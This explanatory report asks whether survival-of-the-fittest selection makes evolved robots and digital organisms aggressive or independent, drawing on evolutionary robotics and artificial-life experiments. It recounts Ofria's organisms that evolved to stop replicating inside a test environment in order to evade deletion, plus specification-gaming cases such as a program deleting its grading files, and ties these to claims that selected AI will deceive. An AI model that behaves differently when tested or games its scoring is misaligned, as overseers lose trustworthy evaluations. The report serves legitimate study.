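# Does survival of the fittest make machines aggressive or independent? Evidence from evolved robots and simulated life

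## How evolution is run on machines

Artificial evolution is a way of breeding programs and robots. A researcher starts with a population whose settings are random, tests each member, copies those that did well while making small random changes, and repeats the process for hundreds of generations or more. Two fields use this method. Artificial life is the study of lifelike processes, such as reproduction and evolution, in software, robots or chemistry. Stepney (2025), in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, describes its subject as life as it could be, whereas biology studies the life we know. Evolutionary robotics produces robot controllers, and sometimes robot bodies. According to Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, Alan Turing proposed a similar method in the 1950s, but the first experiments on robot behaviour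 came only in the early 1990s.

Natural selection also produced animals that kill each other, and some writers expect it to have a similar effect on machines. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives examples from nature: chimpanzees attack other communities, lions commit infanticide, and viruses evolve surface proteins that get them past a host's defences. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that evolution by natural selection generally gives rise to selfish behaviour, though he allows for altruism in limited situations. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) make the stronger claim that where nobody controls reproduction, programs that copy themselves for their own benefit will "reliably" come to cheat, deceive and manipulate others or live off them as parasites. They add in the same abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*,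 that very simple systems already show this.

Some of the people who find all this overblown share the premise. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, in a passage that the forum post *The Selfish Machine* quotes, argues that AI systems need no survival instinct because they never went through natural selection, which rather suggests that they would have one if they had. The real disagreement is with the view in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026): selection by itself implies nothing about selfishness, and everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. (Whether the AI industry resembles natural selection at all is a separate dispute.)

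The claim under test is that competition for survival reliably makes artificial agents aggressive or independent, as its supporters think it did with animals. The effect of competition is hard to test in animals, because nobody can rerun the evolution of lions under different rules. The biologist John Maynard Smith argued that biology has only one evolving system to study, so anyone who wants to generalise about evolution has to look at artificial ones. Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto (2018) repeat his point in *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*.

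### What "fittest" means

Herbert Spencer coined "survival of the fittest" in 1864. Darwin adopted it in the fifth edition of the *Origin of Species* as another name for natural selection, as TalkOrigins Archive's *Evolution and Philosophy* recounts. In biology, an organism is fitter than another in some environment if it is likely to leave more offspring there. This definition doesn't require the strong to beat the weak, which is what the phrase now suggests in ordinary speech.

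Fitness depends on the environment. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reports test-tube experiments in which RNA molecules copied themselves with the help of an enzyme. One mutant RNA resisted a chemical that slows the copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary RNA every 4.1 minutes. Without it, both doubled every minute, so the mutant was fitter only when the chemical was present.

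Lewontin also gave the standard statement of what natural selection needs:

1. Individuals differ (variation).
2. The different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in this respect (heredity).

Any population that meets the three conditions evolves, whether it consists of bacteria or bit strings. Lewontin deliberately left a struggle over scarce resources off the list. His example is two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. If one strain divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30, and each starts from one cell, after three hours there are 512 cells of the first and 64 of the second. The faster strain has grown from half of the population to 89 per cent of it, though no cell has harmed or even hindered another. In a later wording, quoted in the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*,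 Lewontin wrote that any trait that meets the three conditions may be expected to evolve. This applies to both ferocity and running away.

An old objection is that if "fittest" just means "leaves the most offspring", then survival of the fittest is true by definition and explains nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* gives the usual reply, that fitness is a propensity, like fragility. A glass can be fragile and never break, and a fit organism can have bad luck and leave no young. This reply has problems too, because the average number of offspring can mislead. If one lineage has two offspring per member every year and another alternates between one and three, both average two, but every two years the first grows fourfold and the second only threefold. A strategy with large gains and large losses, as fighting can be, can therefore fall behind a steadier one with the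 same average.

To know what the fittest agents will be like, one has to know what gets an agent copied in its particular world. The principle that "the fittest survive" does not specify this.

### One generation, step by step

Floreano and Keller describe a run that shows the full cycle. The robot is a Khepera, a small round machine with two wheels and eight distance sensors, six on one side and two on the other. It has to drive around a looping maze without hitting the walls.

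The robot's controller is a very small neural network. Each sensor feeds one input neuron, and the inputs connect to two output neurons, one for each wheel. Every connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly a sensor reading speeds up or slows down a wheel. For instance, a strong negative weight between the left sensors and the right wheel would slow that wheel when a wall is near on the left, and the robot would turn away. The genome is the list of these weights, written as a string of bits, and it contains no instructions about walls or mazes.

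The experimenters began with 80 genomes of random bits, so the first robots behaved at random. In each genome's trial, the computer turned the bits into weights, the robot drove through the maze, and a fitness function written by the experimenters scored how efficiently it moved. The genomes with the highest scores became parents. In the general method that Floreano and Keller describe, the computer then pairs the parents, swaps sections of their genomes, and changes a few characters at random. The new genomes form the next generation, and the trials start again. This process meets Lewontin's three conditions. The random start and the mutations supply variation, copying supplies heredity, and selection by score supplies the differences in reproduction.

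The experimenters ran this experiment in three separate populations. Within 100 generations, most of the robots drove without collisions. The best ones settled at about half their top speed, and another 100 generations did not make them faster. Their sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds, so a robot at full speed ran into walls before it could detect them. The score did not reward either direction of travel, but they also drove with the six-sensor side in front, because robots that led with the two-sensor side got stuck in corners more often and left fewer copies.

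### Who picks the parents

The maze experiment used explicit selection, meaning that a written score determined which robots became parents. A well-known weakness of this method is that if the task is too hard, every robot in the first generation scores zero, and the scores give no basis for choosing parents (Nolfi and Floreano, 2000, *Evolutionary Robotics*).

Evolution can also run without a score. Under this implicit selection, agents leave descendants only if they manage to copy themselves. The best-known software example is Avida, in which the organisms are short programs. Fortuna (2022) explains in *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* that a program copies itself instruction by instruction into a new region of memory, and that copying errors occasionally insert a random instruction into the offspring. The programs compete for memory and processor time. The fittest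 are those that replicate fastest under the prevailing conditions or, in some set-ups, those that can perform a logic operation the environment rewards.

In *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben (2014) compared the two kinds of selection. They simulated 100 robots, each with a genome of 54 weights, in an arena with 300 coloured pucks. Each robot drove around for about 2,000 time steps, broadcasting its genome over a range of roughly nine body lengths. It then stopped and became an "egg" for 200 steps, collecting genomes from passing robots. At the end it picked one of these, mutated it and started a new life. The egg picked a genome at random in one version and favoured genomes whose robots had collected more pucks in the other. The team repeated each experiment 64 times.

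Picking at random sounds like no selection at all, but a genome that leaves its robot parked in a corner reaches very few eggs. The robots in that version did evolve. They got better at spreading their genomes, up to about 40 deliveries per 1,000 time steps, and they picked up pucks only when they happened to drive over them. With the puck score switched on, the robots collected far more pucks and spread their genomes at about the same rate. (Haasdijk and colleagues use the phrase "implicit fitness function" for something else, a score that rates results and ignores how the robot got them. A score like that still picks parents, so it belongs under explicit selection.)

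Experimenters still influence implicit selection, because they decide how far a broadcast carries and how long each individual lives. When Haasdijk and colleagues cut the broadcast range to about a third of a body length, selection pressure built up more slowly and stayed much weaker. Bredeche and colleagues note more generally that the pressure on a robot population comes from the score and the environment together. If attackers take over a world without a score, one still has to ask what they lost and gained by attacking there.

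### Simulated and physical robots

Most of this work happens in simulation because real robots have to drive in real time and they wear out. A typical run of the puck experiment took just under eight minutes on one processor core. For experiments with predator and prey robots, Floreano and Keller report ten replicates of 100 generations in simulation and three replicates of 25 generations on hardware.

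Evolution exploits every feature of a simulation, including its errors. A controller that depends on unrealistic friction, for example, will fail on a real floor. Roboticists call this problem the reality gap. Remedies include adding noise to the simulation, testing each genome in several environments, and periodically checking the results on real robots. Floreano and Keller write that the controllers in their essay behaved the same way after transfer to real robots. Another option is embodied evolution, reviewed by Bredeche and colleagues, in which robots exchange and select genomes among themselves while they work, with no central computer choosing parents. Results from physical robots are scarcer than simulated ones, but a trait that appears in both is unlikely to be an accident of the software.

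### What counts as aggression and independence

Writers on this subject use "selfish" very loosely. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* applies it to an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that are also harder to interpret. No experiment with wheeled robots could test a claim that uses the word so broadly, so narrower definitions are needed.

In this report, aggression means an action that harms another agent by reducing its energy, lifespan or number of offspring. The definition covers only behavior, so applying it doesn't require guessing at the agent's feelings. Outgrowing a rival in a flask of broth doesn't count as aggression, but catching prey does. In Floreano and Keller's predator experiments, however, a "catch" is a touch, and it harms the prey only because the experimenters' scoring rule counts it as harm.

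Independence covers three different things, and a robot can have one without the others.

- **Energy.** The agent keeps itself supplied. Floreano and Keller describe robots that evolved to return to a charging area with about 10 per cent of their (simulated) battery left.
- **Acting without instructions.** Nearly every evolved robot does this from the first generation, because the network drives the wheels and no operator is involved. Here independence is part of the design, and selection can't take the credit for it.
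- **Putting its own continuation before an assigned task.** This is the worrying one. Haasdijk and colleagues show how it could be measured, since they separate viability (staying in operation and spreading genomes) from usefulness (doing the job) and note that the two can conflict.

Stepney's definition of a living being merges some of these, as do press stories about runaway machines such as the predator robot Gaak. In her definition, a living being has agency, meaning that it pursues goals it sets for itself, and self-preservation is among the most basic of those goals. She adds that no virtual system yet meets all of her requirements for life.

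### How to test the claim

An experiment by Floreano and Keller, though not about aggression, shows how the set-up can affect what evolves. Groups of ten small robots pushed tokens towards a white wall. A robot could move a small token alone, and only that robot got a point. A large token took at least two robots, and everyone in the group got a point, whether they had pushed or not. When the group members were unrelated, the robots always evolved to specialise in small tokens. When they were clones, they mostly pushed the large ones. Only the make-up of the groups differed, so neither result alone shows that selection in general makes robots helpful or makes them look after themselves.

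The same reasoning applies to attack and escape. The claim that selection in general produces either trait gains support if the trait appears in most replicates (fresh runs from new random genomes) and keeps appearing when the experimenter changes the scoring, the penalties, the relatedness of the agents and the layout of the world. It loses support if the trait appears under some settings but not others. Replicates alone are weak evidence, because 20 runs that all produce attackers under one rule show only that this rule dependably produces them. Support from implicit selection would be especially strong, because no score there rewards harm directly.

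Results should count for very little if the agents have no means of harming each other, or if harming each other is the only way to score. A trait may also be missing because no early genome came close enough to it for selection to favor it, which is the problem Nolfi and Floreano describe with hard tasks. A likely middle outcome is that aggression evolves across many worlds that share some feature, such as attacks that barely lower the attacker's own fitness or food that one agent can take from another. The claim would then have to be limited to worlds with that feature, and anyone applying it to a new kind of machine would have to show that the feature is present there too.

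## How a selection rule shapes the traits that emerge

If an experimenter breeds only the fastest robots, the next generation inherits their whole genomes, including genes for traits that nobody measured. Most of these traits are as common among slow robots as among fast ones, so selecting for speed doesn't change them. But if fast robots also tend to bump into others, the next generation will be faster and will bump into others more. Bumping is then a correlated trait, one that changes under selection only because it is linked to the selected trait. Machines could become aggressive in this way even if nobody rewarded them for attacking.

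### Selection on several traits at once

Animal breeders have the same problem, and quantitative genetics, the study of inherited traits that vary by degree, has an equation for it:

change in trait means = G × β

Here β is a list of the strength of selection on each trait, measured as how much an agent's relative fitness (its number of offspring divided by the population average) rises when that trait increases by one unit and the others stay the same. G is a square table of inherited variation. Its diagonal holds the genetic variance of each trait, which measures how widely the inherited part of the trait differs across the population. The other cells hold the genetic covariances between pairs of traits. A covariance is positive if genomes that raise one trait tend to raise the other, and negative if they tend to lower it.

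Take speed and collisions with other robots, both on scales that give them a variance of 1, and suppose that their covariance is 0.6. The experimenter selects for speed with a strength of 0.5 and ignores collisions. In one generation the averages change as follows:

- speed: (1 × 0.5) + (0.6 × 0) = 0.5
- collisions: (0.6 × 0.5) + (1 × 0) = 0.3

Collisions rise by 0.3 although no robot gained anything by colliding. If the covariance were −0.6, perhaps because the fast robots were fast because they steered better, the same selection would cut collisions by 0.3. If it were zero, collisions would not change. So knowing exactly how strongly the experimenter selects for speed isn't enough to predict whether the robots will become more dangerous to each other.

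In a robot with a small neural network, a single connection weight can make traits covary in this way. A weight that drives both wheels harder, whatever the sensors detect, makes the robot faster and leaves it less time to turn away.

The experimenter can also select against collisions. Selection of −0.3 would cancel the side effect (0.3 − 0.3 = 0) and hold collisions level. Speed would then rise by 0.5 − (0.6 × 0.3) = 0.32, about a third less than without this selection. Similarly, in Floreano and Keller's maze, faster robots hit walls before they could detect them, and the best robots settled at half speed.

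The equation predicts one generation ahead from current variation. Over hundreds of generations, selection uses up some of that variation, mutation adds more, and the covariances change. If a trait has no inherited variation, its row in G contains only zeros, and selection cannot change it.

### Meeting the letter of the rule

In practice, how strongly selection favors a trait depends on what the score measures, which is often not what the experimenter intended. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who encountered this mismatch or something like it.

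In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would use limbs or move like snakes, but he got tall, stiff towers that fell over, some of them somersaulting to keep going. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before he started measuring. Peter Krcah later tried to breed jumpers by scoring the greatest height reached by the body's centre of gravity, but some runs produced tall towers that didn't move at all. He changed the score to the height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some creatures then improved their measured jump height almost tenfold. They were long poles with a few heavy blocks on top, and they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and flipped over as they fell.

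A random genome needs much less change to produce a tall body than a coordinated jump, so random mutation produces the tall body earlier. Lehman and colleagues explain loopholes in general the same way, saying that exploiting one is often simpler than doing the task.

Exploiting some of the loopholes did damage. GenProg is a system that repairs faulty software by mutating it and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. In one experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target files, and one evolved program deleted the files. The scoring code then gave perfect scores to that program and all its competitors. Deleting the files gave the program no advantage over the others, so it is a poor example of aggression.

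A better example comes from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, where students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could choose squares extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the distant move, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. The network received only the board as input, so it had no information about its opponents' memory. The move helped only because the tournament counted a crash as a loss instead of voiding the game.

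Lehman and colleagues picked these stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection doesn't show how often such things happen. But they think the most common surprise in their field is probably a gap between the intended and the actual selection.

### Organisms that played dead

Charles Ofria's case is more troubling, because his organisms got past a test meant to remove them. They were self-copying programs like those in Avida, and Ofria was studying how they cope with high mutation rates. According to *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), selection at such rates favours the group of related genotypes with the highest average replication rate, so even the fastest replicator can lose if most of its mutants replicate poorly.

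An organism could therefore succeed by tolerating mutations. It could also succeed by performing tasks, which let it run its code faster and replicate sooner. Ofria wanted to study tolerance on its own, so he tried to block every mutation that raised the replication rate. According to Lehman and colleagues, the system paused whenever a mutation occurred and measured how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment. It deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and let the others live. Replication rates should then have stopped rising. They held steady at first but later, to Ofria's confusion, began to climb.

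The test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. They looked inert in the test and survived it, then replicated faster than their ancestors in the main population. Lehman and colleagues compare this to an animal playing dead in front of a predator.

Organisms could evade Ofria's test without understanding that they were in one. In Avida, as Fortuna describes, programs read 32-bit numbers from their surroundings, and certain instructions skip or jump to another part of the genome depending on the numbers in the program's registers. The same genome can therefore run different instructions in different environments, and a change in the inputs can even turn a program that reproduces into one that can't. A chance mutation that made copying depend on the input would have been enough to keep a fast mutant's speed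 from showing up in the test. Ofria's rule then deleted the fast mutants whose speed did show up and spared the rest.

Ofria first tried drawing the test inputs from the same random distribution that the organisms encountered outside the test. This helped, but replication rates still rose because the organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time, at random. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of not doing it during the test and passing. The system tested only new mutants, so exact copies of one that passed were not tested. About half of those copies would then do the task and replicate faster.

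Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test. He instead tracked replication rates along each line of descent and deleted, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry assert that very simple systems already deceive, and Ofria's organisms are a fair example if deceit only means behaving differently where a test applies. Nobody directly rewarded them for playing dead in the test. It helped them only because fast replication produced more descendants in the main population, and because an organism could distinguish the test environment from its own or pass the test by luck. Playing dead stopped helping once Ofria measured replication where the organisms lived. His case supports the narrow claim that selection will favour agents that hide a trait in a test if the trait benefits them everywhere else, rather than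 a claim about selection in general.

### Robots that only had to meet

Ofria's rule combined a natural advantage with a test, but Bredeche and Montanier (2010) used no test or score in *Environment-driven Embodied Evolution in a Population of Autonomous Agents*. In their algorithm, mEDEA, each simulated robot runs for 400 time steps, during which it drives around, broadcasts its genome over a short distance and stores the genomes it receives. It then deletes its own genome, picks a stored one at random, mutates it and starts again. A robot that has received no genomes stands still until an active robot comes within range.

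The random choice still favours genomes that reach more robots. If every robot has four genomes in its store, a genome that reached six robots will have 6 × ¼ = 1.5 descendants on average, and one that reached two will have half a descendant. If every robot received the genomes of all the others, each genome would have the same chance of being chosen, and the population would change only by random drift.

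The 100 robots first spent 75 generations in an arena with a few obstacles and no need for energy. They evolved to avoid the obstacles and didn't explore much. Then the experimenters made energy necessary. A robot used one unit per step, could store 400, and got 100 from each food item, so it needed four items per lifetime to break even. Food also grew back more slowly when more robots were active, and with all 100 active, an eaten item took ten generations to return.

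The number of active robots fell sharply and then recovered, as the few genomes that could cope spread through the population. The later robots travelled long distances, with some circling, so they didn't get stuck where the food had run out. Under some conditions they also steered towards food they detected. In 3 of 100 runs the whole population died out. Where robots survived, their average energy balance stayed around zero, which was enough to live on. Bredeche and Montanier suggest that gathering more energy would have left less time for meeting other robots.

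Competition and scarcity, without a score, produced robots that foraged just enough. This doesn't show that the robots were peaceful, because they had no way to attack each other. Each had wheels and a radio, and the most it could do to another was eat food before the other reached it. The robots weren't fully independent either, since the experimenters refilled the ones that ran flat. *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*, a longer account by Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues, uses "aggressive" to describe an environment where food regrows slowly, and "battles" for tests that compare genomes from different generations. In each battle, the researchers copied each of ten genomes into ten robots, switched off mutation, and counted the copies of each genome after 100 generations. Genomes from later generations usually did better,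 and no robot harmed another.

In another experiment from the same account, the researchers put a "sun" at one end of an empty arena and moved it to the other end every 50 generations. The robots could detect its direction and distance, but it gave them no energy or other direct benefit. The researchers tried 213 combinations of population size and radio range, with 24 runs of each, and classified one randomly chosen run per combination by eye. In 59 per cent of these the robots gathered near the sun, and in 8 per cent they gathered at the opposite end. Another 20 per cent ended in extinction, mostly in small populations with weak radios. With 50 robots or more, 85 per cent of the runs ended with all the robots heading for the sun.

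Moving towards the sun helped the robots spread their genomes, because genomes spread when robots met and the sun was a good meeting place. A visitor might have wrongly concluded that the robots needed the light. A drive towards a resource, or away from people, can look like a need of the agent when it is only a by-product of the copying rule.

### Adding credit for a task

Haasdijk and colleagues extended mEDEA by giving robots credit for collecting pucks, which increased collecting without slowing the spread of genomes. Selection for moving around came first, but selection for collecting pucks followed almost at once and became stronger after about 200,000 of the million time steps. By the end, hardly any robot that had driven only a short distance had more than one descendant.

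Driving and collecting were correlated here. Robots without credit picked up some pucks by accident while driving, and robots with credit had to drive to collect them, so Haasdijk and colleagues decline to say in general whether the environment or the task exerted more pressure. Their statistics measure whether robots with more of a trait were more likely to have offspring, but part of that association may come from the other trait. To obtain β, one would have to compare robots that collected the same number of pucks but drove different distances.

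In a further experiment, small changes to the credit had large effects. The pucks came in two colours, and the team slowed down robots that collected both, halving the speed of those with an even mix. When each puck counted the same, most populations came to collect almost entirely one colour. When each robot used the genomes it had received to calculate an exchange rate that made the scarcer credits worth more, the populations collected both colours in roughly equal amounts. This correction failed when the team made the speed penalty much larger, but it worked with very unequal rewards. Even when a green puck earned 100 times as much as a red one, the robots still put considerable effort into the red ones.

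Haasdijk and colleagues point out that the task never seriously conflicted with the robots' need to spread their genomes in these experiments, because robots met one another on their way to the pucks. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether robots would abandon the task to save themselves, the kind of independence that worries people.

### Taking the score away

mEDEA never had a score. Anushka Sharma's Genesis platform starts with one and withdraws it. Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, ran 12 populations of 512 simulated agents for 10,000 generations each. In the companion paper, Sharma (2026), in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, explains that the earlier version had scored agents by how fast they acquired energy, and that the new one reduced the weight of this score to zero over 2,000 generations.

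Seven of the 12 populations kept evolving, meaning that at least a tenth of the changes to their genomes typically lasted for more than 500 generations. With so few runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about a third to four fifths. Sharma calls the three forms of failure metabolic overload, monopolisation by a dominant lineage, and saturation with neutral drift (changes that make no difference to survival). Even in the seven successes, the complexity of the agents' behaviour levelled off and stayed there.

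Genesis evolved agents "without fitness functions" in the sense that Sharma removed the single number that ranked them. Her own criteria for survival remained, so the system lies somewhere between explicit and implicit selection. It rejected genomes that used too much energy. It chose survivors by comparing agents on energy efficiency, resource acquisition and the stability of their interactions, and an agent lost to another that was at least as good on every count and better on one. Two further mechanisms kept the population going. One tightened or relaxed the constraints to keep 70 to 90 per cent of agents viable, and the other thinned out dominant lineages and brought back old genomes. When Sharma switched off either mechanism, more than 90 per cent of the runs failed.

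Sharma then let agents deposit a chemical in their surroundings, to test whether changing their own environment would make them more complex. In control populations, agents used the energy a deposit requires but released no chemical. After 50,000 generations in each of 20 runs, the agents' behavior was no more complex with the chemical than without it. In a later version with a different kind of genome, the networks did become more complex, but the tests of whether this growth was useful all used a single random seed.

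None of these agents attacked another, but they could only move, deposit the chemical or stay idle, so Genesis provides no evidence either way about aggression. It is evidence against the idea that a population left to itself will keep getting more capable, since five of the 12 stalled and the rest reached a ceiling.

### Can an experimenter breed anything?

A sceptic could object that all these results are artefacts of how the experimenter chose the score. She can breed whatever trait she likes by rewarding it, so an experiment that produces killers or helpers shows only that she chose to breed them. On this view, artificial evolution can't tell us anything about nature or AI.

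Experimenters often can't breed the traits they want. Sims wanted walkers, Ofria wanted replication rates to stay flat, and Sharma wanted complexity to keep rising. Lehman and colleagues argue that a model that surprises its makers can't just be reflecting their biases. But Sims got towers that fell over because of a rule he had written, and they disappeared when he changed it. His surprise is good evidence that he didn't rig the result, but not that the result would hold under another rule.

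The objection does hold against single runs in which the score directly rewards the trait. If robots get points for ramming each other and they evolve to ram each other, we learn little about selection. But even a horse breeder who always picks the fastest animals learns whether speed is heritable, how far it can increase, and what else changes with it, though she can't conclude that wild horses are getting faster.

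Comparisons are much harder to dismiss. The mEDEA robots began to travel further after the experimenters made energy necessary, although the experimenters kept the same rule for copying genomes and never scored the robots on distance. Miras, Ferrante and Eiben (2020), in *Environmental influences on evolvable robots*, evolved simulated modular robots under different environmental conditions and found that the conditions affected their bodies, controllers and behaviour, some more than others. Such findings show what changes when the conditions change, and they are possible because the experimenter can set those conditions.

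The claim under test is general, which the sceptic also overlooks. A single well-made world where agents can attack and have something to gain by it, but don't, would weaken the claim, whoever built that world. One case would also be enough to show that aggression *can* evolve when no score rewards it, and the cannibals of the simulated world Polyworld may be such a case. We can't tell from either kind of case how often aggression evolves.

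Applying these findings to animals or AI requires knowing what gets copied (β) and which traits vary together (G) in the new system. Floreano and Keller deliberately gave their robots simple genomes that set the weights of a few dozen neurons. In a network that small, one weight can easily link speed to collisions. Whether competence is linked to deceit in large language models is a separate question that would require measurements of those models.

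## Predators and prey evolved against each other

The robots described so far competed for pucks, food or radio contact, and none could attack another. In hunting, one side's gain is the other side's loss. Researchers reproduce this conflict through coevolution, the evolution of two or more populations whose success depends on each other. In 1979 the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described how such a contest can become an arms race, in which better predators select for better prey, which select for better predators, and each side keeps its improvements. Experiments with artificial predators and prey can test whether competition escalates like this and show what kind of hunters it produces.

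### Two robots in a small arena

Floreano and Nolfi (1997) first reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *God Save the Red Queen!* They used two Kheperas, the small wheeled robots from the maze, in a square arena with 47-centimetre sides. The predator had a camera with a 36-degree field of view. The prey had no camera but could drive twice as fast, at up to 160 millimetres per second. The prey also carried a black stick that stood out against the arena's white walls.

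In *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots*, Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada report that the infrared distance sensors on both robots detected a wall at about 3 centimetres but another robot only at about 1 centimetre. The prey therefore noticed the predator only at the last moment and then had to outrun it, while the predator could see the prey from across the arena. The prey also had blind spots at its left and right rear.

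Nolfi and Floreano (1998), in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, ran the experiment in simulation with 100 predators and 100 prey. They let both populations evolve for 100 generations and repeated this ten times from new random genomes. Each robot had ten trials, against the best opponents of the previous ten generations. A trial ended when the predator touched the prey or after 500 steps of a tenth of a second each. If the predator touched the prey, it scored 1 and the prey 0. If the prey lasted the full time, it scored 1 and the predator 0. The 20 best robots in each population then left five mutated offspring each. (Floreano and Keller, in their later essay, give populations of 80.)

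For the physical robots, Floreano and colleagues used populations of 20 and ran 25 generations, which took about 40 hours. They scored the robots by how long the prey avoided contact. If the predator touched the prey after *t* of the 500 steps, the prey scored *t*/500 and the predator 1 − *t*/500. A catch after 100 steps gave the predator 0.8 and the prey 0.2. Neither scoring rule gives a predator points for following the prey or getting close to it.

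The camera scanned more slowly in dim light, which made the prey harder to track. The prey exploited this in exploratory runs before the main ones, so the team hung a halogen lamp over the arena.

### Hunters that wait

Some predators evolved to chase the prey. But on the physical robots, the best predator of generation 13 turned on the spot and attacked only when the prey came within a certain distance. By generation 20, the best prey spun in place and dodged as the predator approached. When the predator missed, it drove in a small circle and attacked again, until it happened to hit the prey on a side without sensors.

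Floreano and colleagues ran new simulations to check how general this was. They selected the robots by time to contact as before, but also recorded how far apart the two robots stayed. The prey did tend to keep their distance. The predators waited for a good moment to attack rather than trying to get close, and they judged the distance by how fast the prey moved across their field of view.

In the most extreme strategy, which Floreano and Keller call the "spider", the predator backed up against a wall and waited for prey that drove along the walls at full speed. The prey's sensors detected the predator too late because the predator's body reflected less infrared light than the white wall behind it.

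A spider hardly moves, but it harms the prey as much as a chaser does. Other researchers had scored predators partly on how close they got to the prey, and a score like that would probably have selected against waiting.

### Why winning more does not show progress

A robot's score depends on its opponents, which also change. If predators catch the prey in half of their trials at both generation 20 and generation 80, both populations may have stayed the same, improved a great deal or got worse. If the predators' success instead rises to 70 per cent, they may have become better hunters, or the prey may have become easier to catch.

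Biologists call this the Red Queen effect. Leigh Van Valen took the name in 1973 from the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

In the simulations by Floreano and colleagues, the scores of predators and prey began to rise and fall in opposition within 20 generations. Neither side came to dominate, even in runs of 500 generations. Such scores can be misleading, however. In the physical robots, the predators' scores dropped after generation 20, partly because the predators had temporarily lost the ability to avoid walls. They hadn't needed it for a few generations because they quickly found and approached the prey. When the prey went back to driving along the walls, predators that missed them crashed.

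Floreano and Nolfi devised the Master Tournament to measure real progress. After a run ends, the best predator of each generation meets the best prey of every generation, which takes 10,000 trials for 100 generations. If there had been an arms race, the best predator of generation 80 would catch nearly all the prey of generations 1 to 79, and the best prey of generation 80 would escape nearly all the earlier predators.

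Nolfi and Floreano found nothing like this in their basic experiment. Predators did about as well against later generations of prey as against earlier ones. Average tournament scores across the ten runs did not rise in 100 generations.

A full tournament is impractical when each comparison takes a long time. In *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004) needed 288 games to decide which of two strategies in a robot duel was better. So they kept a list of dominant strategies and added a new champion only if it beat every strategy already on the list. A population that only switches between old strategies adds nothing to the list.

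### How strategies cycle

Switching back and forth is what Nolfi and Floreano's robots did, in all ten runs. The cycle had four steps:

1. Chasing predators catch prey that sit still near a wall, because the prey often fail to detect them in time.
2. Prey that drive fast around the arena escape the chasers, so fast driving spreads.
3. Predators that stay where they are and strike as the prey comes past catch the fast drivers, so waiting spreads.
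4. Prey that sit still are safe from predators that never approach, so sitting still returns, and chasing returns after it.

In the best run, fast driving appeared among the prey at generation 21, disappeared at generation 36, and returned at generations 58 and 98. Waiting predators first appeared at generation 10, gave way to chasers at generation 38, and returned at generation 57. The prey usually switched first. The cycle is less regular in real robots and populations than the four steps suggest, because each strategy has many variants and wins only some of the time. Simione and Nolfi (2019) note in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* that similar cycles occur in nature, for example among side-blotched lizards.

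Nolfi and Floreano argue that cycling between strategies can be the best available response. If no single strategy works against every opponent, selection favours lineages that can switch to the right strategy with a few mutations over lineages that are good at one way of hunting.

### What turns a cycle into an arms race

Nolfi and Floreano changed the experiment in several ways to see whether the cycling would stop. They first borrowed the Hall of Fame method, which keeps the best robot of every generation as a future test opponent. Each robot now met ten opponents drawn at random from all earlier generations, so a predator that gave up chasing would lose points against old prey that sat still. Scores in the Master Tournament rose steadily and came close to the maximum. The robots refined the same kinds of strategy they had used before instead of dropping them.

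Next, they gave the prey a camera with a 240-degree view and went back to using opponents from only the last ten generations. Scores in both populations now rose even without a Hall of Fame. Prey that saw the predator coming could get better at escaping, whereas prey with only short-range sensors soon reached their limit and had to switch strategy.

Adding the Hall of Fame to this version made the tournament curves rise even more, but in direct contests the resulting robots did somewhat worse than robots evolved without it. Nolfi and Floreano suggest that as old opponents accumulate, the pressure to beat current ones weakens. A rising curve in the Master Tournament can therefore exaggerate progress, particularly when the robots evolved against the same opponents used in the tournament.

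A richer environment helped less. When each robot was tested in five different arenas, some runs showed clear progress, but the average rose only slightly, and only in the first 20 generations. The idea was that skills such as avoiding obstacles remain useful whatever the opponent does, so a sudden switch that destroys them does more harm.

According to Nolfi and Floreano, an arms race lasts as long as both sides can keep improving their current strategies. For this to happen, there must be strategies that beat all earlier opponents, and mutation must be able to produce them from the robots' existing behavior. Otherwise, the populations probably cycle through the same strategies.

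The best robots from an arms race may still be easy to beat. Nolfi and Floreano took the best robots from their runs, kept each one fixed and evolved new opponents against it from random genomes. In most set-ups, the new robots reached perfect or nearly perfect scores within 100 generations. These robots were specialists, good against the opponent they had evolved to beat and others like it.

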